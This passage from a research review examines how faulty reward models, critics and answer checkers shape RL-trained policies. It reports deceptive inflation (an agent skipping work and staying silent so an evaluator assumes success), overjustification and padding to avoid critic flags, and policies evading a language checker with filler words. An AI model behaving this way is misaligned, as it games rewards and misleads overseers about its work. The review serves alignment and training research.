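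Reward models penalize explicit expressions of uncertainty, which are a different form of hedging from vagueness. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers on reasoning and knowledge questions. All five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase than with it. Adding the phrase to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

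Together, the two results suggest that a policy could gain reward by leaving out specifics while sounding confident. This is an inference from separate experiments on different reward models, and neither experiment trained a policy. So a critic's false objection to a plain, correct claim would not necessarily teach a policy to add caveats, because the reward model may already penalize caveats. The policy might lose less reward by replacing the claim with a more general one.

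### Taking a bias out of a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these biases by adding training pairs. They chose pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and kept the other answer as the winner. These pairs trained the reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it had the feature. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature cut the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed.

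Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where conflict fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length it fell by 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11. Conflict rose by about four points for sycophancy and nearly five for structure, but these changes were also too small to distinguish from zero.

This remedy works only for a feature the developer has already identified. A developer whose critic invented errors for unchecked slices would have to discover that pattern before writing pairs to counteract it. Those pairs would also need a different design, because the added pairs always make the answer with the feature the worse one, whereas in the slice case a correct plain program lost. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less foresight. During training, it changes answers without changing their meaning, measures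 how much the reward model's preference shifts, and gives less weight to pairs where it shifts a lot. The paper reports more robust preference models, but the method still depends on choosing changes that expose the shortcut.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a public reward model, with a penalty for each token in the answer. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty caused neither change. They note that a length penalty discourages hedging, because caveats take up space, and that reward models already score confident answers higher.

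Developers who notice that critics have made their policy wordy might try the same penalty. It would remove needed caveats along with unneeded ones, and measuring only length would make it look successful. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none came with enough evidence to prove that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or harming quality. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a policy or select answers, then measuring the correctness and several other features of the resulting answers.

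### Overjustification: paying to look good

The reward models discussed so far favoured padding because they learned the wrong lesson from their labels. A reward model that learns its labels perfectly can also favour padding if the evaluator sees only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case mathematically. The evaluator sees observations such as a log file, forms a belief about what the agent did, and prefers the run that seems to have the higher value. RLHF then trains the agent to do what looks best to this evaluator.

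The underestimation error is how much better a run is than it looks to the evaluator, and the overestimation error is how much worse it is than it looks. A policy overjustifies if it has a lower average underestimation error than the truly best policy but also a lower true value, meaning that it gives up real value to make its good work visible. Deceptive inflation is looking better than the best policy by increasing the overestimation error. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF produces a policy that is not truly optimal, and the best policy is not optimal under RLHF, then the trained policy must show overjustification, deceptive inflation or both, compared with the best one. The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour fully determines what the evaluator sees.

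Their everyday example is a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour each week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. A student anxious to look diligent might describe the work for the full hour, which tells the adviser more but leaves no time to plan.

In a more formal example, an agent has installed Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A quiet installation writes to the log only if it fails, so the log looks the same whether the agent succeeded or never tried. A verbose installation proves success but clutters the log. The example's formulas imply a value of 5 for a successful installation, −1 for a failed one and 0 for skipping it. Suppose also that installation succeeds 90% of the time and that the clutter reduces the value by 1. The apparent value of each choice depends on how likely the evaluator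 thinks it is that a silent log means success.

| The agent's choice | True value | Apparent value if the evaluator thinks success 50% likely | Apparent value if the evaluator thinks success 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 4.4 | 2.15 | 3.95 |
| Install with a verbose log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Quiet installation is the best choice, but RLHF never trains the agent to do it here. A suspicious evaluator trains the agent to write verbose logs, which is overjustification. A trusting evaluator trains it to skip the work and stay silent so that the evaluator assumes success, which is deceptive inflation. With these numbers, the agent switches between the two behaviors at 70%. Lang and colleagues ran small simulations with an artificial evaluator, and the agent's choices mostly matched the predicted thresholds.

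They did not model critics, but a critic can change what an evaluator believes. Suppose a critic objects to every silent log because nothing shows that NumPy was installed, and this lowers a trusting evaluator's belief that it was from 90% to 50%. The agent then switches from skipping the installation to doing it verbosely, and the true value rises from 0 to 3.5. An overly suspicious critic can therefore help when evaluators are too trusting, though it also makes the logs more cluttered.

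Unlike the verbose log, the unneeded length check in the hypothetical `last_n` function gives the evaluator no new information, since she could already see the whole program and the critic's claim about it was false. The check only removes the feature that the critic attacks. It still fits the definition of overjustification, because the evaluator undervalues the padded program less often and the padding makes it slightly worse.

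In the worked example, the critic flags 30% of plain correct programs and 10% of padded ones. These rates can be used to estimate how much of a program's value a policy might sacrifice to avoid flags. Suppose that a rater who believes a flag considers the program worthless, and that the reward model learns her average verdict. If she believes half of the flags, padding raises the reward even when it lowers a program's value by up to 10%. If she believes all of them, the limit is 22%.

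Extra explanation can also fail to change a critic's verdict. In the debate experiment, the critic repeated its faulty trace after the proposer had corrected it. With such a critic, a policy gains nothing by justifying its work more fully, but it might gain if it stops writing the kind of code that the critic misreads.

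## Injected errors: how a policy reacts when correct answers with one feature are rejected

If a critic keeps misjudging one kind of correct answer, a policy might stop writing answers of that kind. Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic without a critic or a rater. They altered an always-correct checker so that it rejected correct answers with a chosen feature, then trained a policy on its verdicts. Their experiments cover only the step from reward to policy, but they are the most direct test of this avoidance so far.

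### Arithmetic with a faulty checker

In each problem, the policy had to add and subtract three to six numbers with several decimal places, such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. It had to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, and the checker compared the boxed number with the true result. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the larger OLMo3-7B. They set the difficulty so that both started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an accurate checker.

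Training ran for 500 steps. In each step the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems, and the DAPO algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for its group of four. The faulty checker supplied these rewards. The accurate checker scored the same answers, but its scores were not used for training, so the researchers could track both the policy's reward and its true accuracy.

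In some runs the checker rejected correct answers at random, at a rate of 20% or 50%. In others it rejected every correct answer that contained `\[`, the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. The researchers chose this code because it was the most common formatting in answers from policies trained with the accurate checker. The opposite rule rejected every correct answer that lacked the code. The harshest rule rejected every correct answer that the language-detection program langdetect classified as English. Under all of these rules, wrong answers received no reward.

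### How training moves a policy off a feature

Suppose a group of four answers contains two correct answers with `\[`, one correct answer without it, and one wrong answer. The table gives each answer's advantage, which is its reward after the usual group normalisation. The advantage sets how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

| Answer | Advantage with the accurate checker | Advantage when the checker rejects `\[` |
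|---|---|---|
| Correct, with `\[` (two answers) | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Correct, without `\[` | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | −0.58 |

Under the faulty checker, training pushes the two correct answers with `\[` down exactly as much as the wrong one, but the only answer it pushes up is correct. Training pushes up only correct answers in the other groups too, because an answer must be correct and contain no `\[` to get any reward. The policy therefore becomes more accurate while using `\[` less, and a wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a correct one.

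If every correct answer in a group contains the code, all four answers get the same reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

A simple model shows how this slows learning. Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability c and uses the feature with probability f, independently of each other. A correct answer then earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns nothing, so the signal for correctness is only 1 − f of its normal strength. An answer without the feature earns c on average and one with it earns nothing, so the policy also gains by dropping the feature. If the log odds of each habit move in proportion to the gradient of the average reward, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy and uses the feature 90% of the time follows this path:

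| Accuracy | Answers with the feature | Correctness signal, relative to an accurate checker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% |
| 40% | 74% | 26% |
| 60% | 51% | 49% |
| 80% | 23% | 77% |
| 90% | 11% | 89% |

This imaginary policy takes nearly three times as long to reach 90% accuracy as it would with an accurate checker. By then the feature has almost disappeared from its answers, so the checker makes few mistakes. In the real runs, the policies also first unlearned the formatting that triggered rejections, then improved, and ended close to the reward they would have reached without the injected errors.

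Random rejections leave the policy no such way out, so the signal stays weaker throughout training.

### Accuracy after 500 steps

After training, the researchers gave each policy 500 new problems and sampled 16 answers to each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
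| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without `\[` | 85.1 | 84.6 |

Qwen lost at most 1.5 points under any of these errors. OLMo lost half a point when the checker banned the code, 8.9 points when the checker required it, and 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random. Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random error delays training without much effect on the final result, which fits Qwen's results better than OLMo's. A longer run might have closed OLMo's gap, but they did not report one.

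They also don't explain why it was harder to train OLMo to adopt the code than to drop it. Perhaps the untrained model seldom wrote it, so the rule that required it rejected nearly every correct answer at first. A critic that complains of omissions works like the rule that requires a feature, while a critic that complains of what an answer contains works like the ban. If OLMo's result generalised, false complaints about omissions would reduce accuracy more than false complaints about content, but the result covers only one feature and one model.

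Two other training algorithms gave similar patterns, as did a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and a small instruction-tuned Qwen model. When the researchers repeated their main experiments with three random seeds, the type of outcome stayed the same but reward levels varied modestly, so half-point differences in the table mean little.

### Chinese answers and repeated English words

The language rule rejected nearly every correct answer at the start of training, so the policy could learn only from the rare correct answers that langdetect did not classify as English. The rejection rate still fell quickly, and both models improved at arithmetic after a longer delay than the format rule caused.

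Qwen avoided rejection by learning to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing English but inserted repetitive English words that led langdetect to misclassify the text. These added words served only to get past the checker, which makes them very similar to defensive verbosity. OLMo's behavior also suggests that a policy facing a critic may not need to drop the feature the critic objects to, if a simple addition is enough to prevent the complaint.

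The accurate checker looks only at the number in the box, so it counts a Chinese answer as correct even if the person asked in English and reads no Chinese. In this experiment, a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen a delay and then a full recovery, even though the answers had become less useful to the person who asked for them.

Avoiding one error can also change how a policy responds to another. The researchers combined the language rule with a second rule that accepted wrong answers if they contained a certain English word. If both rules applied to an answer, it was rejected. Because Qwen had switched to Chinese, it did not use the English word, and its training only slowed. OLMo's accuracy collapsed completely under the same rules.

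A policy can't recover if a checker rejects every answer to a whole class of questions, because the answers to each question then get equal rewards and the policy learns nothing about that class. Egashira and colleagues point out this limit. A critic that flagged every direct answer on some topic but let refusals through would be worse, because refusals would then get more reward than answers.

### When the feature is worth keeping

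Dropping `\[` costs nothing in arithmetic, since the sum comes out the same however the policy formats it. Other features help the policy get the answer right. Suppose that answers with some feature are correct with probability c₁ and answers without it with a lower probability c₀. If the checker wrongly rejects a share ρ of the correct answers that have the feature and makes no other mistakes, the policy earns more by dropping the feature when

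ρ > 1 − c₀/c₁

With c₁ at 90%, a policy would stop using a feature that adds five points of accuracy once the checker rejected about 6% of the correct answers containing it. The threshold is 11% for a feature that adds ten points and 33% for one that adds thirty. A rule that rejects every correct answer containing a feature, like the rules in the experiments, would eliminate that feature, however useful, as long as the policy could sometimes succeed without it. The previous section's limits on how much value a policy would give up for padding come from the same comparison.

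If a critic often misreads recursive functions, which call themselves, a policy trained on its complaints might switch to loops. This is harmless for a function that sums a list. For a function that walks through nested folders, the loop version is longer and easier to get wrong, but the policy might adopt it anyway. The arithmetic experiments can't show such a loss because no banned feature was needed for a correct answer.

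### Whether wrongful acceptances do more harm

The researchers who ran the debate experiments regarded wrongful rejections as the smaller problem, and Egashira and colleagues also found wrongful acceptances more damaging. When their checker accepted wrong answers with an easily produced feature, accuracy usually stalled far below the level of clean training, and in the worst case fell almost to zero. Once nearly every answer passes, the rewards in each group are equal again and learning stops. In the runs with wrongful rejections, learning stalled at the start and then resumed.

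*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the argument. It studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution, in a system that samples N answers and returns one that the reward model accepts. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, α the rate at which the model accepts wrong answers and β the rate at which it rejects correct ones. If β is zero, accuracy can't rise above p / (p + (1 − p)α), however many answers the system samples. With p at 20% and α at 10%, that ceiling is 71%. If α is zero, accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. With p still at 20%, rejecting half of the correct answers lowers the chance that at least one correct answer passes from 97% to 81% with 16 samples, but with 64 samples the chance is still above 99%.

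The theorem covers each error separately, but real checkers make both. When both are present, the paper's formula for the accuracy of accepted answers gives a ceiling of p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]. In the same example, adding a 50% rate of wrongful rejection lowers the ceiling from 71% to 56%, and more sampling can't make up the difference. Wrongful rejections are harmless in the long run only if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. The theorem also assumes selection from a fixed policy, with error rates that don't depend on the style of the answer, so it doesn't cover avoidance.

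Agrawal and colleagues then trained a small Qwen policy with their own reward model, PRISM, in place of a standard one. On a benchmark of reasoning steps, PRISM cut wrongful acceptances from 69% to 47% but raised wrongful rejections from 4% to 13%. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 42.5% with PRISM and 31.2% with the standard model. With PRISM, accuracy also rose on two other tests, fell slightly on two and stayed at zero on one. This fits the view that wrongful acceptances matter more than wrongful rejections, but the swap changed both error rates at once. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one error can increase the other, and they leave the problem of achieving both high precision and high recall to future work.

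Rad and colleagues' work on random errors in code training offers a more direct comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that when two checkers preserved the same fraction of the signal, 0.3, the one that mostly rejected correct answers trained a policy to a score of 16.0, and the one that mostly accepted wrong ones trained a policy to 14.6. Clean training reached 20.8. The 1.4-point difference between the two kinds of error is much smaller than the 4.8 and 6.2 points by which they fell short of clean training.

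In the arithmetic runs with random errors, neither false acceptances nor false rejections were consistently worse. Qwen finished at 82.2% when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers and at 84.1% when it rejected half of all correct ones. OLMo finished at 87.4% with false acceptances and 80.0% with false rejections.

The policy's accuracy might explain some of this. If a policy is correct 90% of the time, a checker that rejects half of its correct answers gives the wrong reward to 45% of all answers, while a checker that accepts half of its wrong answers gives the wrong reward to only 5%. If the policy is correct 20% of the time, those figures are 10% and 40%. Among random errors, wrongful acceptances would then do more harm on hard tasks, such as the coding problems where clean training reached only 20.8, and wrongful rejections would do more harm late in training on easy tasks. No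 experiment here tested that explanation, and Qwen's result doesn't support it.

### A sweep that cannot rank the errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied both error rates in one experiment. They trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and measured the share of tests its programs passed on 90 other problems. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem. The corrupted checker then randomly either kept all the passes in that group or turned them all into fails, and separately either kept all the fails or turned them all into passes.

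Peak reward averaged 0.900 with clean training and was 0.892 when the rates of wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance were both 5%. It was 0.896 with 50% wrongful rejections and 5% wrongful acceptances, 0.878 with those rates swapped, and 0.781 with both at 50%. A quick reading suggests that a checker can reject half of all correct answers with little effect on peak reward, and that wrongful acceptances do more harm.

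Plesner and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. Every setting used the same single random seed, and four clean runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.010, so a gap of 0.018 could easily be chance. In another pair of settings, the difference was in the opposite direction, with a peak of 0.860 at 50% rejections and 15% acceptances and 0.886 with those rates swapped.

The design also makes the two errors almost indistinguishable to the algorithm. If only the first error occurs, all 16 programs get zero, and if only the second occurs, all 16 get full marks. The rewards are equal in both cases, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If both errors occur, the ranking reverses, and if neither does, it stays intact.

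| Wrongful rejections | Wrongful acceptances | Peak reward | Groups intact | Groups reversed | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.892 | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.896 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.878 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.781 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The two middle rows have identical effects on the groups, so the type of error did not cause the difference in their peaks. In the last row, intact and reversed groups cancel out on average, yet the policy improved on its starting score of 0.487. The corruption did not remove a fixed penalty for answers without a code block, so the policy could still learn to finish its answers in the right format. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from formatting and how much from better programming.

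Gupta and Joshi cite this study as advice to prioritise precision, meaning few wrongful acceptances, but according to the study's analysis, the sweep can't establish that precision should take priority.

In the study's main experiments, a single random decision inverted the test results of a whole group. At rates up to 20%, the average reward late in training was within one point of the clean runs, though a loss of up to about four points is within the statistical uncertainty. When the corruption was applied to individual programs instead, a 10% rate lowered the peak from 0.900 to 0.864, but this setting had only two seeds. Errors on individual programs can change which one looks best within a group. A critic's false flags also fall on individual answers, so they resemble this more harmful kind of error.

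### How far the random–systematic distinction goes

Gupta and Joshi argue that some studies seem to contradict each other because they tested errors with different structures. Studies that found imperfect checkers good enough mostly flipped rewards at random, while a study that found noisy data destructive used wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. In their view, random errors mostly slow learning, errors that a policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and wrongful rejections remove signal without rewarding wrong behaviour.

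Systematic wrongful rejections, though, can do less damage than random ones. OLMo lost half a point when a rule rejected every correct answer containing `\[`, because it could stop writing `\[`. It lost 13.5 points to random rejections at half that rate, because it couldn't avoid them. A learnable pattern in wrongful acceptances damages correctness, but one in wrongful rejections can do little harm to correctness and change the style of the answers instead. Style change is the outcome that matters most for false-positive critiques, but these studies measure it least.

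Format rules can also lower accuracy. In one experiment from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, a policy trained with format-dependent rejections scored 20.4 without correction and 31.2 with it. The correction sends a sample of rejected answers to a second checker, estimates the rate of wrongful rejection, and uses it to set the size of each update. If the estimated rate is 50%, a rejected answer gets a weight of −0.5 and an accepted one +0.5, so the average weight for correct answers is zero. But if the rejections all fall on one format, correct answers in that format always get −0.5 and those in other formats always get +0.5. The correction can therefore improve accuracy while the policy still learns to avoid the format.

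The distinction also doesn't explain why models react so differently to the same random error. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when random flips affected 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they affected 30%. They attribute such differences partly to the length of training, the penalty on drift and the policy's existing behavior. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Their survey is also only partly independent support for the distinction, which they took from Egashira and colleagues.

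### A fixed rule is not a critic

The rule against `\[` gives the same verdict on the same text throughout training, but a critic might flag a correct function in one sample and approve it in the next, or object to an idiom only in long programs. Egashira and colleagues tested intermittent rules only for wrongful acceptances, where a rule that destroyed accuracy when it always fired had little effect when it fired half the time. By the threshold above, occasional false flags should still eliminate a feature that has no value, but more slowly, while a useful feature might survive.

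A policy can also fully satisfy a fixed rule. Once it stops writing `\[`, the wrongful rejections end and only correctness separates the answers. But a critic that must comment on every answer may find something else to object to after the policy drops the first feature. The false flags would then continue indefinitely, and the policy might lose one harmless habit after another, or the errors might behave more like random noise.

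The arithmetic policies also received the checker's verdict directly. With a critic, the verdict usually reaches the policy through a rater and a reward model, and the reward model may penalize the wrong feature. If most of the recursive functions that lose comparisons are also short, the policy could learn to write longer programs that still use recursion. A more realistic experiment would reject perhaps 5% to 30% of correct answers with a feature, vary the rejections with the surrounding text, and train a reward model on the resulting preferences before training a policy.

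## Tests and answer checkers that reject correct work

Ordinary training data contains wrongful rejections that nobody added deliberately. The tests used to reward coding models and the answer checkers used for mathematics both reject some correct work. In several recent studies, researchers measured how often this happens and trained policies with and without repairs.

### Hidden tests that check unstated details

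SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 programming tasks from GitHub projects. Each task has a snapshot of a project's code, an issue (a bug report or request for a change), and the tests that came with the project's own fix. The policy reads the issue and the code but not the tests. It writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and gets a reward of 1 if the patch passes every test and 0 otherwise.

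Developers of such collections usually confirm only that the original code fails the tests and that the project's own fix passes them. A test can meet both conditions and still reject other correct fixes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, searched SWE-Gym for such tests. They count a rejection as wrongful when passing requires information that neither the issue nor the code provides. In one example from moto, a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services, removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise a particular error, according to the issue. The hidden test also requires an exact error message that isn't in the issue, so a patch that raises the right error with different wording fails.

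The researchers traced each rejection to a single assertion, a line in a test that checks one thing about the code. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rated every assertion in the tests that the original code fails, without knowing how often a policy solved the task. If either model suspected an assertion, both wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the issue but differs from the project's fix in the suspect detail, and ran the tests on it. Running the tests shows whether the assertion rejects the witness, but a model still has to judge whether the witness is a reasonable reading of the issue. When the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's witnesses and debated. The review and debate cleared 171 of the 374 tasks that reached that stage.

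Of the 2,001 tasks the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had an assertion that rejected a reasonable witness. About half of these involved behaviour beyond the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and some tasks had more than one problem.

The errors were most common in tasks that looked hardest. The researchers had an untrained policy, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each task eight times. In their sample of original tasks, 74% of those the policy never solved had a flawed test that the researchers couldn't repair, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding the missing error message to the moto issue raised the policy's successes from zero to seven out of eight. Average successes rose by 2.1 out of eight on 154 repaired tasks and didn't change on 92 unrepaired tasks that the researchers measured again. However, a repair can also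 give a hint. In one task, the added sentence named the function that the test calls, which revealed where the fix belonged.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the verdicts without AI help and without knowing what the models had decided. For all eight suspect assertions from never-solved tasks, both agreed that the issue and the code left the detail open. For the suspect assertions from sometimes-solved tasks, both agreed on this in only 25 of 37 cases. The lower agreement matters because the policy learns mostly from tasks it sometimes solves.

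### Which rejections reach the policy

As in the arithmetic experiments, the policy learns only from groups of answers whose rewards differ. In training on the original tasks, tasks that had flawed tests and were never solved made up 11.1% of all groups but under 1% of the groups with differing rewards.

Tests that reject only some correct patches are a different problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that the reward then favours patches that happen to match details missing from the issue. Their example comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The issue was a proposal to phase out a way of passing text to one function, and it gave no wording for the warning to users. The hidden test required the exact wording of the project's warning. In one training group, all eight patches added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that wording passed. Four of the others failed only this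 test.

This algorithm subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the two passing patches had an advantage of +0.75 and the other six had −0.25. Training therefore discouraged the four patches with different wording as strongly as the two that failed for other reasons. The policy may have memorised the sentence, since the pandas code is public.

Sometimes-solved tasks with flawed tests made up 16.6% of the original training set and supplied 19.5% of its informative groups, or 12.2% counting only verdicts that both models upheld. To see how often the flaw decided the reward, the researchers removed the suspect assertions from 20 of these tasks and re-ran the tests on the rejected patches. About 30% then passed, and 26 of the 49 informative groups contained at least one such patch. The reward did separate reasonable patches by unstated details, but this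 alone doesn't show what the policy learned.

### What cleaning the labels changed

To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues built three sets of 512 tasks with similar difficulty. The first contained original tasks. The second contained audited tasks, after they had fixed or removed those with flawed tests. The third contained the same audited tasks with extra tests that catch wrong patches. As a control, they also replaced the never-solved tasks in the original set with sometimes-solved ones, a common way to filter training data without examining the tests.

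They trained Qwen3.5-9B on each set three times, with different random seeds, and tested it on two benchmarks from other software projects. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
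| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every audited run had a higher average gain across the two than every original run. The control earned the highest reward during training but showed no such gain on new tasks, so a developer who chose a task set by training reward would have picked the wrong one.

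These results are consistent with the argument about partial rejection but don't isolate its effect. The control kept the flawed tasks that the policy sometimes solved, which supplied 19.9% of its informative groups, and it didn't improve, as the argument predicts. But the audited set also contained never-solved tasks that a correct patch could pass. These supplied 6.9% of its informative groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set and none in the control. Practice on hard but fair tasks could therefore explain some or all of the gain, and the researchers acknowledge that their runs can't separate the two causes. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of replacing flawed tasks with sound ones. A run that replaced only the 85 flawed sometimes-solved tasks would be a more direct test.

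The researchers also didn't measure whether policies learned to match unstated details. Most of those details are specific to one task, and a policy that learned the pandas sentence would gain nothing from it in another project. Across many tasks, such rejections may have acted more like random error than like the rule against `\[` in the arithmetic experiments. The policy could satisfy that rule by changing one habit.

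A policy might still carry over the habit of doing more than the issue requires, since that could raise its chance of passing the many flawed tests that check behaviour beyond the issue. In another moto task, the issue asked for one function to return its results in pages, but the tests required a second function to do so too. Of 40 training patches, 30 failed only the test of the second function. Only one patch changed that function, and it was the only one rewarded.

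The extra tests were meant to reduce wrongful acceptances. About a quarter of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks' original tests were wrong, and the extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. Benchmark scores didn't change detectably. This is only weak evidence that wrongful acceptances are harmless, because the extra tests covered just 143 of the 512 tasks and the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches.

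### Correct mathematics in the wrong form

Mathematics problems usually have a single right answer, but a policy can write it in many forms. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. They had a model answer about 250,000 problems four times each and collected 226,000 answers that the checker rejected even though they were in the required box. Two other models re-examined these answers, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. A manual check of 200 found one mistake.

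The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrongful, not the share of correct answers that were rejected. The model wrote roughly a million answers. If nearly all the answers outside the audit were correct and accepted, the checker rejected about one correct answer in ten. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from another study, in which a rule-based checker had a 10.4% false-negative rate on a mathematics benchmark.

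Most of the errors arose because the answer or the key contained ordinary words. The next most common cause was formatting, such as a missing space, followed by notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality. A policy could avoid some of these rejections by changing how it writes answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a study in which policies learned to add the box that a checker looks for, which is harmless. Xu and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy instead.

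Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every answer to about half of the questions. For about 15% of all questions, it did so even though model judges found at least one correct answer. The policy learned nothing from these questions. To recover them, the researchers trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers the rule-based checker has rejected. It added 6% overhead to training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with each checker.

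| Benchmark | Rule-based checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

Almost all of the 2.64-point gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because rule-based checkers tend to misjudge the answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average rose by only 0.18 points. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 2.8 points overall and about 1.6 on those three. The researchers also trained on questions that had already produced wrongful rejections, so the benefit for an ordinary training set could be smaller. Gupta and Joshi report that another checker, far more accurate than the rule-based one it replaced, improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also note that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts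 wrong answers.

A developer could instead leave out questions whose answers are hard to check. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a set with easily checked answers, it scored 53.01% on HardVerify-Math, lower than when they trained it with the faulty checker. The two sets differed in other ways, but the result suggests that leaving out hard-to-check questions can leave the policy without practice on some kinds of problem.

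### Estimating the error rate by appeal

A developer who can't repair every wrong rejection can try to estimate how many there are and adjust training accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* sends a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV on appeal. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 450 of 1,000 answers and rejects 550. TinyV reviews 55 of the rejected answers and overturns 15 rejections. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated 150 wrong rejections. If the 450 accepted answers are all correct, there are 600 correct answers, and the checker wrongly rejects 25% of them. The method averages this estimate over recent training steps.

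At that rate, the correction gives an accepted answer a weight of +0.25 and a rejected one −0.75, so correct answers still average zero. Wrong answers average −0.75 if the checker never accepts them. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of correct ones. The algorithm has to skip its usual group normalisation. The two weights differ by 1, as the original rewards do, so subtracting the group's average would undo the correction.

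The researchers compared four ways of scoring answers during training. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Rule-based checker | Model as judge | Appeals only | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
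| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals with the correction beat the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone, which only restored rewards when TinyV overturned a rejection, did worse than the rule-based checker for three of the four policies. This would be odd if wrongful rejections were the main obstacle to learning, except that the appeals changed very few rewards. For the smallest Qwen policy, about 8% of answers went to appeal and TinyV overturned 23% of those rejections, so fewer than 2% of all rewards changed.

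The estimated rate may also matter less than the method's logic suggests. Changing the estimate shifts both weights by the same amount, and the researchers acknowledge that in theory this doesn't alter the expected update. When they deliberately supplied wrong rates in a test with artificial errors, accuracy barely changed. The corrected runs also omitted group normalisation, which let them learn from groups in which the checker rejected every answer, and this might account for part of the gain. A run with no normalisation and no estimated rate would help to separate the two explanations.

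### Defensive code

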